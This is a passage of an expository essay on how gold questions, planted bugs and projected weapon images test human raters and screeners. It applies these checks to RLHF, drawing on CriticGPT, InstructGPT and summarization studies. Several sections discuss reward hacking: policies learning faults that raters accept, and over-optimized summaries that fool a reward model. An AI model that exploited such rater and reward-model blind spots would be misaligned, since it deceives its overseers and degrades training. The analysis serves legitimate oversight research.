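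Splitting test questions evenly among the kinds of mistake works less well as the list of kinds grows. With five kinds, a rater who misses every case of one kind but gets the rest right still scores 80% and keeps the job. At a 70% threshold, an even split removes such a rater only if the list has three kinds or fewer. With a longer list, the company has to score each kind separately or rely on feedback to correct her. Feedback may have mattered in the similar-names case for the same reason. At a 70% threshold, a rater could have failed every new question about similar names and kept the job, as long as those questions made up less than 30% of her gold questions.

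Even and proportional splits both give no weight to a mistake that is missing from the list. Hettiachchi and colleagues recommend that gold questions represent the whole dataset and cover its edge cases. That is good advice, but somebody has to recognise the edge cases first, and nobody at CrowdFlower had recognised similar names as one until the audit.

### Why CrowdFlower could catch up

Finding the mistake late did CrowdFlower little harm because ratings don't affect which business records come in. If raters accept a dental supplier as a dentist, the directory doesn't fill up with dental suppliers. The supply of confusing records stayed much the same while the company looked for the problem, so gold questions based on one round's mistakes were still useful in the next. Any raters who joined in the meantime would have seen similar records and would probably have made the same mistakes.

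An auditor could also find the right answer by comparing addresses or telephone numbers, and a rater who read the feedback could see the difference. One cycle of auditing, writing questions and giving feedback can bring a lasting improvement on this kind of mistake.

When the ratings train a model, the same delay can do much more harm. Suppose a fault that raters like appears in 0.5% of a chatbot's answers, and each round of training doubles its share, the most that is possible when picking one answer from each pair. An audit after four rounds would find the fault in 8% of answers. An equally rare mistake in a business directory would still affect about 0.5% of records, however long the company took to find it.

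Writing gold questions would still help the chatbot's developer. If raters learn to reject the fault, their new ratings will make it less common. But the reward model has already learned from the old ratings, so the developer also has to correct or discard those ratings and retrain. A directory company only has to send the affected records back to its raters.

The chatbot may then learn a different fault that raters also accept. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, for example, blocking the first kind of worthless answer that spread would presumably have let another spread, if the rater accepted it more readily than the model's other answers. The developer might need several cycles to get the result that CrowdFlower got from one.

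Catching up is still possible. A developer who audits after every round will find a fault earlier, while it is rarer, than one who audits after every fourth round, although finding a rarer fault takes a larger sample. Feedback on one fault may also teach raters to check for similar ones. CrowdFlower's results don't show how often this would happen with a model in training, because the source of CrowdFlower's difficult cases did not change.

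### Raters who learn to recognise the test

CrowdFlower's raters adapted by learning which questions were gold. Oleson and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 97% to 85% over four jobs as this happened, so the error rate rose fivefold.

Raters who exploit this knowledge are gaming the check, whereas the raters in the similar-names case were honest but mistaken. An audit of ordinary answers can detect both problems, but they need different remedies. New gold questions of the same kind can catch a rater who has memorised the old ones, but not one who has never noticed similar names, because a new question about the wrong city still tests only whether she checks the city.

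Feedback makes gold questions easier to recognise. When a rater learns that she got a question wrong, she also learns that it was a test question, and she can remember it or tell others. Hettiachchi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback of their method, the only one of the five they tried that improved quality. A company that wants to train raters well and keep its test questions secret therefore needs a steady supply of new ones, which is the main reason to generate them automatically.

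The deeper problem is that many raters see the same gold questions. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) explain in *All That Glitters Is Gold* that this happens because known answers cost money, so the gold set is always small. In a typical job, an ordinary task might go to three people while a gold question goes to nearly 30. Raters who pool what they have seen can work out which questions are probably gold, even if no single rater sees any question twice.

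To estimate the possible damage, Checco and colleagues replayed the records of two real jobs in which people had labelled political texts. They assumed that every rater shared information and spent time only on questions that seemed likely to be gold. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% threshold in both jobs, so the company would have seen acceptable scores for raters who were ignoring much of their work. Raters finished in a fifth of the original time in some versions of the first job, and in about half the original time in the second.

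This is close to a worst case for the company. Checco and colleagues expect the time saved to be negligible if only one rater in ten shared information. The replay also assumed that raters would use what they knew to skip work, which real raters may not do.

### What raters did when they knew

Checco and colleagues tested that assumption with 244 raters from 46 countries. The raters read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a size problem, a fit problem, or neither. Each page had five reviews, one of which was a gold question. One group worked as usual, another saw a coloured box that marked every gold question, and a third saw unreliable marks that missed some gold questions.

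Raters with reliable marks averaged 87.3% accuracy per page, compared with 79.4% for raters without marks, and spent about the same total time on each page. They spent more time on the marked questions but didn't neglect the others.

It is unclear how much accuracy improved on unmarked questions, because the published figures are inconsistent. Checco and colleagues report that it rose from 63.6% to 92.3% after the first three pages. But four in five questions were unmarked, and the whole-page averages make much more sense if the figures for gold and unmarked questions were swapped. If so, accuracy on unmarked questions rose from about 82% to 87% over the whole experiment, and from 76% to 86% after the first three pages. On either reading, knowing which questions were gold did not make raters less accurate on the others.

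Checco and colleagues suggest that raters worked better because they worried less about hidden monitoring, but say the reasons are uncertain. Unreliable marks had no measurable effect on accuracy or time, perhaps because raters distrusted them and carried on as usual.

The setting may have encouraged good behaviour. The same researchers supplied the marks and paid for the work, so a rater might have expected them to look at every answer. The experiment was also short, and raters who behave well for a few pages might start skipping questions after several weeks. CrowdFlower's accuracy fell over four jobs, which suggests the risk is real even if most raters are honest.

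Interviews also suggest that many raters wouldn't exploit the information. In *Addressing labour exploitation in the data science pipeline*, Bates, Gerakopoulou and Checco (2023) asked 20 American crowdworkers about a tool that would identify gold questions for them. Four were largely positive, nine had mixed feelings and seven were largely negative. Some called it cheating, and several worried about the quality of the data. One had written a similar program when he was new to the work, and other workers had expelled him from their online community for it.

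One worker in favour said that a warning would prompt him to pay more attention to an odd question, which is roughly how raters behaved in the experiment, so those in favour didn't necessarily want to skip work. A missed gold question can cost a worker her pay, and some interviewees earned only two or three dollars an hour. But the researchers acknowledge that paying participants through Mechanical Turk after the interview may have made them less candid. Workers would also have had an obvious reason not to admit that they wanted to cheat.

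### Keeping gold questions secret

Checco and colleagues also looked at how a company could hide its gold questions. The simplest defence is to write more of them, so that each appears less often. They estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of a job, because the people who write the answers earn far more than the raters. Giving each ordinary task to more raters also costs money and seemed to help little.

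They then tried a simpler method in their replay of the first job, showing raters whichever gold questions had appeared least often so far. This changed accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points and time by only a few seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. With a small gold set, choosing the least-shown question was almost the same as choosing at random.

Someone who recognises gold questions may rush through the rest, so timing is another possible clue. Checco and colleagues warn that a company acting on this clue would also catch honest people who work fast. They think keeping good raters for longer is more promising. Each newcomer has to take an initial test, so a job done by a few experienced people exposes its gold questions less often than one done by many newcomers. Experienced raters also tend to do better work.

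In their view, the best defence would be to generate questions that are always new, as Oleson and colleagues proposed. The questions would have to differ in more than a detail or two, because raters can recognise a pattern as well as a repeated question. That takes careful design at the start of each job, so automatic generation saves less money than it first appears to. A program can also generate only the kinds of mistake that its designers have described. CrowdFlower could have produced thousands of new records with the wrong city and still have missed the businesses with similar names.

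## Planted bugs in code and planted weapons in baggage scans

CrowdFlower altered correct records to see whether raters would notice. For much the same reason, software teams plant bugs in programs and airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Both fields have also worked on problems CrowdFlower left open. OpenAI tried to make its planted bugs hard to find, and airports have compared screeners' scores on planted images with their results when people try to smuggle in real weapons.

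### Estimating how many errors remain

A team that reviews a program knows how many errors it has found but not how many it has missed. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed planting some errors first, which engineers now call error seeding. Suppose the team plants 20 errors, and its reviewers find 16 of them along with 40 natural errors. They have found 80% of the planted errors. If they have also found 80% of the natural ones, the number of natural errors in the program is

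planted × natural found / planted found = 20 × 40 / 16 = 50,

and 10 of them are still there.

With so few planted errors, the estimate is rough. Reviewers who find 16 of 20 could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the number of natural errors between about 42 and 71. If the team had planted 200 errors and the reviewers had found 160, the range would be 47 to 54.

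A bigger problem is that natural errors may not be as easy to find as planted ones. Several quite different programs would give the team almost the same results:

| | Natural errors in the program | Natural errors found | Planted errors found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural and planted errors equally easy to find | 50 | 40 | 16 of 20 | 50 |
| Natural errors half as easy to find | 100 | 40 | 16 of 20 | 50 |
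| 50 ordinary errors and 100 that reviewers never find | 150 | 40 | 16 of 20 | 50 |
| 50 ordinary errors and 100 that reviewers find 1% of the time | 150 | 41 | 16 of 20 | 51 |
| Planted errors half as easy to find as natural ones | 50 | 40 | 8 of 20 | 100 |

If the program also has 100 undetectable errors, it has 150 errors in total, not the 50 the team estimates, and reviewers have found 27% of them instead of 80%. The team can't discover this from the review, because a program with only 50 errors would produce the same results. Planting more errors would only make the team more confident in an estimate near 50.

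The bottom row shows that the estimate can also be too high. A team that plants unusually subtle errors will overestimate the number of ordinary ones, which is usually the safer mistake. But planting subtle errors doesn't reveal errors of an undetectable kind. If the program in the bottom row also had 100 undetectable errors, the estimate would still be 100, but the true number would be 150.

### How OpenAI made planted bugs hard to find

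In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted bugs to train and test CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model that comments on other models' code. OpenAI wanted it to help raters judge ChatGPT's answers. To check whether it did, the researchers needed test items that would challenge both an experienced programmer and a strong model.

The programmers were contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT's training. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to review each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up in manuals. They could also decline a task, and did so 4% of the time. Since they spent that long on each review, haste probably doesn't explain most of what they missed.

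Contractors from the same pool planted the bugs:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote and edits it to introduce a subtle bug.
2. She describes the bug as though she had caught it in a code review.
3. She checks that a critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. She ranks several critiques of the altered code, including her own description of the bug.

OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the third step, but the step still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critic models to find. The researchers twice replaced the critic with a newer one, so a bug that fooled an early model might not have qualified later. They also trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the planted bugs had no crude giveaway, although larger models did better.

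Planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for when they compared critiques. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, but they agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a particular bug. Planted bugs also improved training. In automated tests, critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse at finding bugs, including natural ones.

### Planted bugs and bugs that raters had already caught

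McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers on natural bugs, which came from ChatGPT answers where a rater had given a low score and pointed out a clear problem. These bugs were less severe than the planted ones and easier to find, so the planted bugs were not too easy, at least by this standard.

But the natural set contained only bugs that a rater had caught. A bug that every rater missed could enter only the planted set, and only if a contractor happened to think of it. Comparing the two sets therefore can't show how planted bugs differ from natural bugs that nobody has found.

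Both CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, CriticGPT's lead was smaller, and contractors preferred its critiques in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models, but say these contractors were representative of those who worked on ChatGPT. They attribute the contractors' results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, then to the difficulty of some bugs.

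The number of planted bugs a reviewer catches means little without the number of false alarms, because a reviewer who calls every line faulty will catch every planted bug. The models were more prone than people to report nonexistent bugs and trivial problems, and the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also tended to catch more real ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, an improvement that the catch rate alone doesn't show.

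The planted bugs also limited what CriticGPT learned to report. Most of its training data contained planted bugs, and a version that relied on reinforcement learning alone learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. This version's performance relative to ordinary ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. Researchers who looked only at planted bugs would have seen its improvements but not where it got worse.

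The researchers could recover much of what the model missed by generating many candidate critiques and choosing one with a formula that rewarded both quality and length. This improved results on both planted and natural bugs. They could also adjust the formula to allow more or fewer false alarms, but they could choose that setting sensibly only because they had a second set of bugs that hadn't been planted.

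### Errors in answers marked "flawless"

CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in real training data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on many ChatGPT answers that a first rater had marked "flawless", mostly unrelated to code. Whenever it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

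The 24% figure covers only "flawless" answers in which the critic reported a problem, so it doesn't show that 24% of all "flawless" answers had serious errors. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to 6% of "flawless" answers. If the critic had flagged a quarter of the answers, the problems that contractors confirmed would also amount to 6% of all "flawless" answers. In that case, the critic would have saved contractors a lot of reading but might not have found more errors than a second reader. Because the models sometimes invent problems, some contractors may also have lowered a rating after reading a persuasive but false critique.

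The second contractors caught their 6% without help, so many of the first raters' mistakes were individual ones that an agreement audit could find. CriticGPT may also have found errors that a second rater would miss, but we can't tell how many by comparing the two percentages, because they describe different sets of answers.

### Whether harder planted bugs are enough

OpenAI's method deals well with the common complaint that gold questions are too easy. It uses bugs that a strong model has already missed at least once, so a rater can't pass by noticing a missing bracket.

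The method does less to address the complaint that gold questions contain only faults that somebody anticipated. The critic could show that a bug was too easy to find but couldn't suggest a different one, so contractors still had to think of, insert and explain every planted bug. The check also favoured bugs that a model missed, and people may miss different ones. A model in training may produce faults that nobody would think to plant, such as incorrect programs that pass the raters' own tests.

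In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used difficult bugs that nobody had planted. They sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard programming problems and paired a solution that passed the automatic tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and could not run the code. They struggled with many pairs, and model critiques did not significantly help.

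McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contest was uneven, because they had sampled many solutions to each problem but only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version, and the contractors had less time and fewer tools than in the main experiment. The result is weak evidence about whether skill at finding planted bugs carries over to other bugs, but it shows that repeated sampling can turn up bugs that both people and a critic miss, even though no one designed them to be deceptive.

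McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differ considerably from the errors models naturally make, and they suggest training models to plant bugs instead. Such a model might produce bugs that no contractor would think of. Its bugs would probably resemble a policy's exploits most closely if it were rewarded for getting them past human raters. Researchers would still know where each bug was, but somebody would have to confirm that the change broke the code.

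### Planted weapons at airports

Airport screeners search X-ray images for bombs and guns that almost never appear, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, or TIP, which inserts stored images of prohibited items into the scans of passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was projected. If it was, she examines the scan again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

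TIP combines gold questions, feedback and a rater score. The score is the screener's hit rate, the share of projected items she detects. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a minimum, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of these scores so far. It analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million projected items. Buser and colleagues first measured the scores' reliability, the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences in performance rather than luck. They split each screener's results into two halves and checked how closely the halves agreed.

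Reliability rises with the number of images in a predictable way. If it is r for a given number of images, then for k times as many images it is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In the first six months, it took 93 images per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough to compare screeners roughly. It took 357 to reach 0.9, which is preferable when a screener could lose her job over her score. By the last six months, the number of images needed had roughly doubled, to 189 and 728, and no screener saw as many as 728. The average hit rate had gone up, so most scores were close to the maximum and differed less between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

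### Scores compared with real smuggling attempts

A score can be reliable and still measure the wrong skill. The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Buser and colleagues compared the results of nearly 1,200 of these tests with the screeners' threat image projection (TIP) scores from the surrounding months.

Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. Those with higher TIP scores did better. For each standard deviation increase in the TIP hit rate, the odds of success were nearly 1.5 times as high, so a screener who would otherwise find 79% of items would find about 85%. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier comparison that found a moderate correlation between TIP scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another. Their own sample is much larger and is good evidence that skill with projected images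 carries over to real objects.

The comparison is better evidence for the ranking of screeners than for their scores. Screeners detected a higher share of projected items than of items in covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of projected weapons will probably detect fewer than 90% of real ones. Detection also depended heavily on difficulty, with the odds of finding the item in the most complex covert tests about an eighth of those in the simplest.

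Some of the link between the two scores could come from caution rather than skill. A screener who stops more bags will detect more projected weapons and catch more covert testers, even if she is no better at telling a weapon from a hairdryer. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, because the system recorded only how many other bags screeners rejected in total, and many of those contained too much liquid or broke some other packing rule.

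The covert testers also carried guns, bombs, knives and other known threats, the same categories as in the TIP library. The tests therefore show that a screener who detects a projected knife is more likely to detect a real one, but they can't show how well she would detect a kind of weapon missing from the library.

### Projected weapons that look artificial

TIP scores might be misleadingly high because some projected images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from their own airport. The screeners saw a visible artifact in 24% of the images, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at an odd angle to everything around it. They judged 26% to be unrealistic scenes, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide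 it. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the images.

Most of the problems came from trays of loose items such as shoes, wallets and laptops. When the system projected the weapon into a tray, 65% of the images had a problem, compared with 8% for bags and suitcases. Using bags more often would help, but Riz à Porta and colleagues advise keeping some weapons in trays so that screeners don't stop checking trays.

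The artifacts affected detection less than their number suggests. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) showed 83 other screeners the same images in a simulated screening task, sometimes with the projected weapon and sometimes without it. Screeners detected weapons more easily when they were at an odd angle, but not when they seemed to pass through other objects. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that removing every badly aligned weapon would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

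This is reassuring for airports, although the estimate doesn't cover implausible hiding places such as the top of the purse. The screeners who rated the images could report only the artifacts they consciously noticed. Even so, most of these screeners seem to detect projected weapons because the projections look like weapons.

### From familiar weapons to unfamiliar ones

TIP draws on a stored library of images, so screeners may also learn to recognise particular ones. British aviation security saw signs of this in the system's early years. Screeners steadily improved while the same test images recurred, but their performance dropped sharply when new images replaced them.

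The psychologist J. David Smith and his colleagues reproduced this in the laboratory, according to the University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005). Volunteers searched complex pictures for members of a category they had studied. Their detection improved while particular targets repeated, then fell sharply when unfamiliar targets from the same category appeared. This happened with both abstract shapes and X-ray threats such as knives, guns and scissors. In a companion paper, *Visual search and the collapse of categorization* (2005), Smith's group reported that people had enormous difficulty finding category members in complex displays, even after intensive training and when nothing covered the target.

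Smith concluded that a library of fixed images could inflate screeners' scores and that a test would be more accurate if its targets almost never repeated. The US Transportation Security Administration responded by enlarging its TIP libraries and planned to add new images periodically.

In other experiments, some of the skill did carry over. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, had 16 young adults search X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. In each of the first four sessions, the participants saw 300 images, 60 of which contained a knife from the same set of four. For the fifth session, the researchers switched to four knives of a different shape and told the participants about the change. An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked.

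| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives detected | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Chance of looking at the knife | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Knives detected after looking at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Practice made people better at recognising a knife once they had looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Five of the nine percentage points they had gained carried over to new knives. False alarms hardly changed, so people had not simply become quicker to call everything a knife. Nobody practised on bags without knives for comparison, so some of the improvement that carried over may have come from general experience with X-ray images rather than knowledge of knives.

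Professional screeners at two European airports showed stronger transfer in a six-month training trial. About half of the 372 screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week on a system that could show hundreds of threat objects from up to 72 angles. The others used simpler systems with fewer objects. All took the same test before training and after three and six months. Half of the prohibited items in the test were in the larger system's library, and the other half had similar shapes but were not in it.

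After three months, the screeners on the larger system had improved on the library items by about 1.2 standard deviations at one airport and 1.8 at the other. On the similar items they had never practised, they improved by about 0.9 and 1.2, or roughly three-quarters as much. Screeners on the simpler systems improved slightly at one airport and not at all at the other. Bombs were much harder to detect than guns at the start, but after six months screeners on the larger system detected both equally well. Detection of knives improved least, perhaps because they are small and have few distinctive features.

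These results may conflict less than they appear to, because the trial paired each practised item with an unpractised one of similar shape, while McCarley and colleagues chose two sets of knives that looked different. Screeners in the trial may have recognised the new items because they resembled particular old ones, without learning anything more general about weapons. The variety of practice also differed greatly. Someone who sees the same four knives repeatedly can do well by memorising them, but memorising helps much less with hundreds of objects seen from dozens of angles. None of the experiments varied similarity and variety separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

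Hélie, Turner and Cousineau (2018), in *Can categorical knowledge be used in visual search?*, also question how far Smith's results apply, because his group studied only one kind of category. Yang and Zelinsky asked people to find teddy bears among random objects, showing only some of them the exact bear beforehand. People who knew only that they were looking for a teddy bear took longer, but their eyes still reached it far sooner than chance would predict. Repeating particular bears did not explain this, so a general idea of a category can guide a search. But a teddy bear is familiar and has a distinctive shape, so a knife seen edge-on in an X-ray image is a harder case.

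Repetition is probably a smaller problem at airports with large image libraries. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of every item, and the average screener saw 345 projected images in six months. At that rate, if the system chose images evenly, a screener would see each image only once or twice in four years, and each item, from any angle, about six to 11 times, depending on whether the two libraries shared items. In the experiment by McCarley and colleagues, each knife appeared about 60 times within a few days. Buser and colleagues still list familiarity as a possible reason for the rise in hit rates, alongside experience, training and better staff selection, and they can't separate these causes with their data.

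The transfer results suggest that raters should practise on many varied examples of a fault instead of a few repeated ones. A rater who has seen dozens of false citations in different fields has a good chance of catching the next one. It is much less certain that this practice would help with a different kind of fault, because the experiments tested only new members of familiar categories, such as knives the screeners hadn't seen before. Every bomb in the European trial had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source. A screener who has learned to look for those parts could be no better than a beginner at spotting a bomb without them. Airports could test this by letting covert testers bring items from outside the library's categories.

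## Rater screening at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Often nobody can prove which of two summaries is better, unlike whether a baggage scan contains a weapon. When OpenAI trained its early language models with RLHF, it used its researchers' judgments as the answer key. It hired and kept raters partly for agreeing with the researchers.

OpenAI had a good reason to screen its raters. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project whose raters preferred summaries that copied text from the original, and often disagreed with the researchers. That project's model learned to write summaries that the raters rated as good but the researchers considered fairly poor.

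### Matching the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, an online forum. They hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and checked them in several steps:

1. The researchers compare many pairs of summaries themselves, discuss disagreements with a few raters, and write instructions.
2. A new rater completes paid training on a shared set of pairs. For some pairs, she immediately sees which summary the researchers chose and why.
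3. She stays if she works fast enough and agrees with the researchers often enough.
4. About 10% to 20% of her later work comes from a pool that other raters also judge, so the researchers can measure agreement and show her where she differs.
5. The researchers occasionally judge pairs again to see how well each rater matches them, and they dismiss the worst performers.

Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the original post, because a reader who already knows the story can easily overlook an ambiguity.

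The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. The four-point gap could easily be due to chance, but the raters were not much worse at the task than the researchers who designed it.

If every pair has a correct answer and people err independently, two researchers who agree 73% of the time would each be right about 84% of the time, and a rater who agrees with them 77% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. Shared mistakes would inflate both accuracy estimates.

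The 77% figure also comes from a narrow set of summaries. Stiennon and colleagues measured it on pairs written by a model trained on human examples but not yet on ratings, because the researchers had judged more of those pairs than any others. The weakest raters agreed with researchers only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which each contained two varied summaries from a single model already trained with reinforcement learning. Researchers agreed with each other at about the same rate on those pairs.

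Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion can correct a careless mistake, but it can also lead someone to drop a valid objection, so this figure doesn't show that they were right 95% of the time.

### Why dropping the weaker raters did not help

OpenAI tried leaving out the raters who agreed with the researchers least often, but this did not improve the reward model. It also tried leaving out choices that raters had made with low confidence. Those choices were less useful than confident ones, but including them still improved the reward model.

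OpenAI usually paid for only one rater's opinion per pair so that it could cover more pairs. This makes sense if most of the errors that remained after it dismissed its worst raters were random, because a reward model trained on more than 60,000 comparisons can average out a fair amount of noise. Taking the majority of three raters' choices raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which also suggests that many mistakes were specific to individual raters.

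The experiment says little about shared blind spots, because Stiennon and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy by how well it predicted people's choices.

The researchers also worried that raters' standards might drift over time, so most batches included pairs in which raters compared summaries from the same early model with summaries written by people. The share of raters who preferred one or the other stayed about the same throughout the project. Because the material was of the same kind each time, this is good evidence that the raters' standards stayed stable. But it can't show how well they judged newer policies, whose summaries might contain faults that the early model never produced.

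### Choosing raters for InstructGPT

OpenAI used a more formal entrance test for raters on its next large project, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company chose about 40 raters. Users might ask the model about almost anything, including violence, sex and politics, so OpenAI wanted raters who would recognise sensitive material.

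| What OpenAI looked at | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|
| Agreement with researchers on which texts were sensitive | 75% |
| Agreement with researchers on how to rank several answers | 75% |
| Researchers' scores for the candidate's own answers to sensitive prompts | 6 out of 7 |
| Topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech | None |

The cutoffs were soft, and researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised results. They wanted a team that could recognise offence to many different groups, but they could not legally hire people by demographic group, so they included the last criterion.

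Three of the four criteria use the researchers' judgment as the standard. A candidate who passes has shown that she can apply their standards to unfamiliar prompts, which is most of what the job requires. If she disagrees with them, she has probably misread an answer or misunderstood the instructions.

But a cutoff like this can also reject a candidate for being right. Suppose one pair in ten on a ranking test includes a false answer that fools the researchers into preferring it 90% of the time. One candidate is fooled just as often, while another usually spots the problem and prefers the false answer only 10% of the time. Both agree with the researchers on 77% of the other pairs.

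The candidate who is fooled agrees with the researchers on 82% of the misleading pairs and scores 77.5% overall. The perceptive candidate agrees with them on 18% of those pairs, scores 71%, and misses the cutoff. She might still get the job if she could explain her choices. The researchers can't discover the problem from the scores because they grade against their own answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of raters from the same companies, without a screening test, to see whether people who had supplied no training data would like InstructGPT too. They liked it about as often as the screened raters did. The unscreened raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones.

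The comparison shows that agreement among raters is a poor indicator of whether they passed a test of skill. It doesn't show that screening made raters worse. OpenAI had screened mainly for sensitivity to difficult material, and people who notice more problems may have more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged different mixes of answers.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people. They divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and measured how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out and 72.4% for the groups used in training. Most of what the reward models had learned therefore applied to other raters, but this would include any mistakes that all five groups made.

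### When the instructions cause the fault

InstructGPT sometimes gave long, evasive answers to simple questions, which may have been a result of raters following their instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the size and weight of the cannonball among the uncertainties.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their model hedged too much partly because their instructions told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. If they are right, a rater who agreed perfectly with the researchers could still have contributed to the problem. Removing the lowest-scoring raters would not have fixed it, and might have made it worse.

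Ouyang and colleagues noticed the hedging anyway, by using the finished model and reading what it wrote. A blind spot in the instructions is not always permanent, because people can recognise bad behaviour that they didn't foresee when they wrote the rules. The researchers thought developers could greatly reduce the hedging by deliberately collecting examples that provoked it.

During training, InstructGPT's raters put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but OpenAI deliberately reversed this order for the final evaluation. A rater well calibrated for training had therefore learned to make some choices that would count as wrong in the final evaluation. InstructGPT still did better than GPT-3 on truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

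### Garbled summaries that raters rejected

Raters can recognise a fault they haven't seen before. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting model so that some would be over-optimized. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by people.

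The summaries improved with light training. As training continued, raters liked them less, while the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

The over-trained policy's worst summaries were obviously bad. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by complaints about his lack of progress. The misspelling "postponees" also appeared in a summary about an employee who watched Netflix all day, and several summaries ended with nearly the same string of swear words. They still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

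This is strong evidence that ordinary raters can catch some new exploits. Very probably nobody had written a gold question about "postponees", but the raters noticed that something was wrong because they understood what a summary was for. The reward model had been trained on a limited range of summaries and gave high scores to text unlike any of them.

However, the policy had trained against the reward model, so it could drift into text that any reader would dislike. The experiment also relied on raters to judge when the summaries got worse, so a fault that fooled both the reward model and the raters would have looked like an improvement.

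Stiennon and colleagues also tested their final reward models for particular weaknesses. They planted errors in some summaries by swapping the roles of the people involved, and the larger reward model preferred the original summary 97% of the time. But when raters had improved a summary by shortening it, the same model preferred the improved version only 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Testing only with swapped roles would have missed this bias towards longer summaries.

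They also found that ROUGE, an automatic measure, stopped tracking raters' judgments as the policy improved. ROUGE scores a summary by how many words and phrases it shares with one written by a person. It agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from the early models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from a policy trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with raters about 62% of the time on those summaries.

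### Fresh comparisons every week

The usual remedy for a misled reward model is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues recommended. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of RLHF, calls this effective but expensive and slow.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers hold conversations with a chatbot and choose between two replies at each step. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Roughly once a week, it updated the reward model and the chatbot and gave the crowdworkers the new chatbot.

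*Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar schedule at Meta, which collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of its chatbot. Meta gathered new comparisons before each round of training because a reward model's accuracy could drop quickly when the chatbot's answers changed.

To see what the new comparisons can repair, it helps to split a reward model's score for an answer into three parts:

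score = quality + rater error + reward model error.

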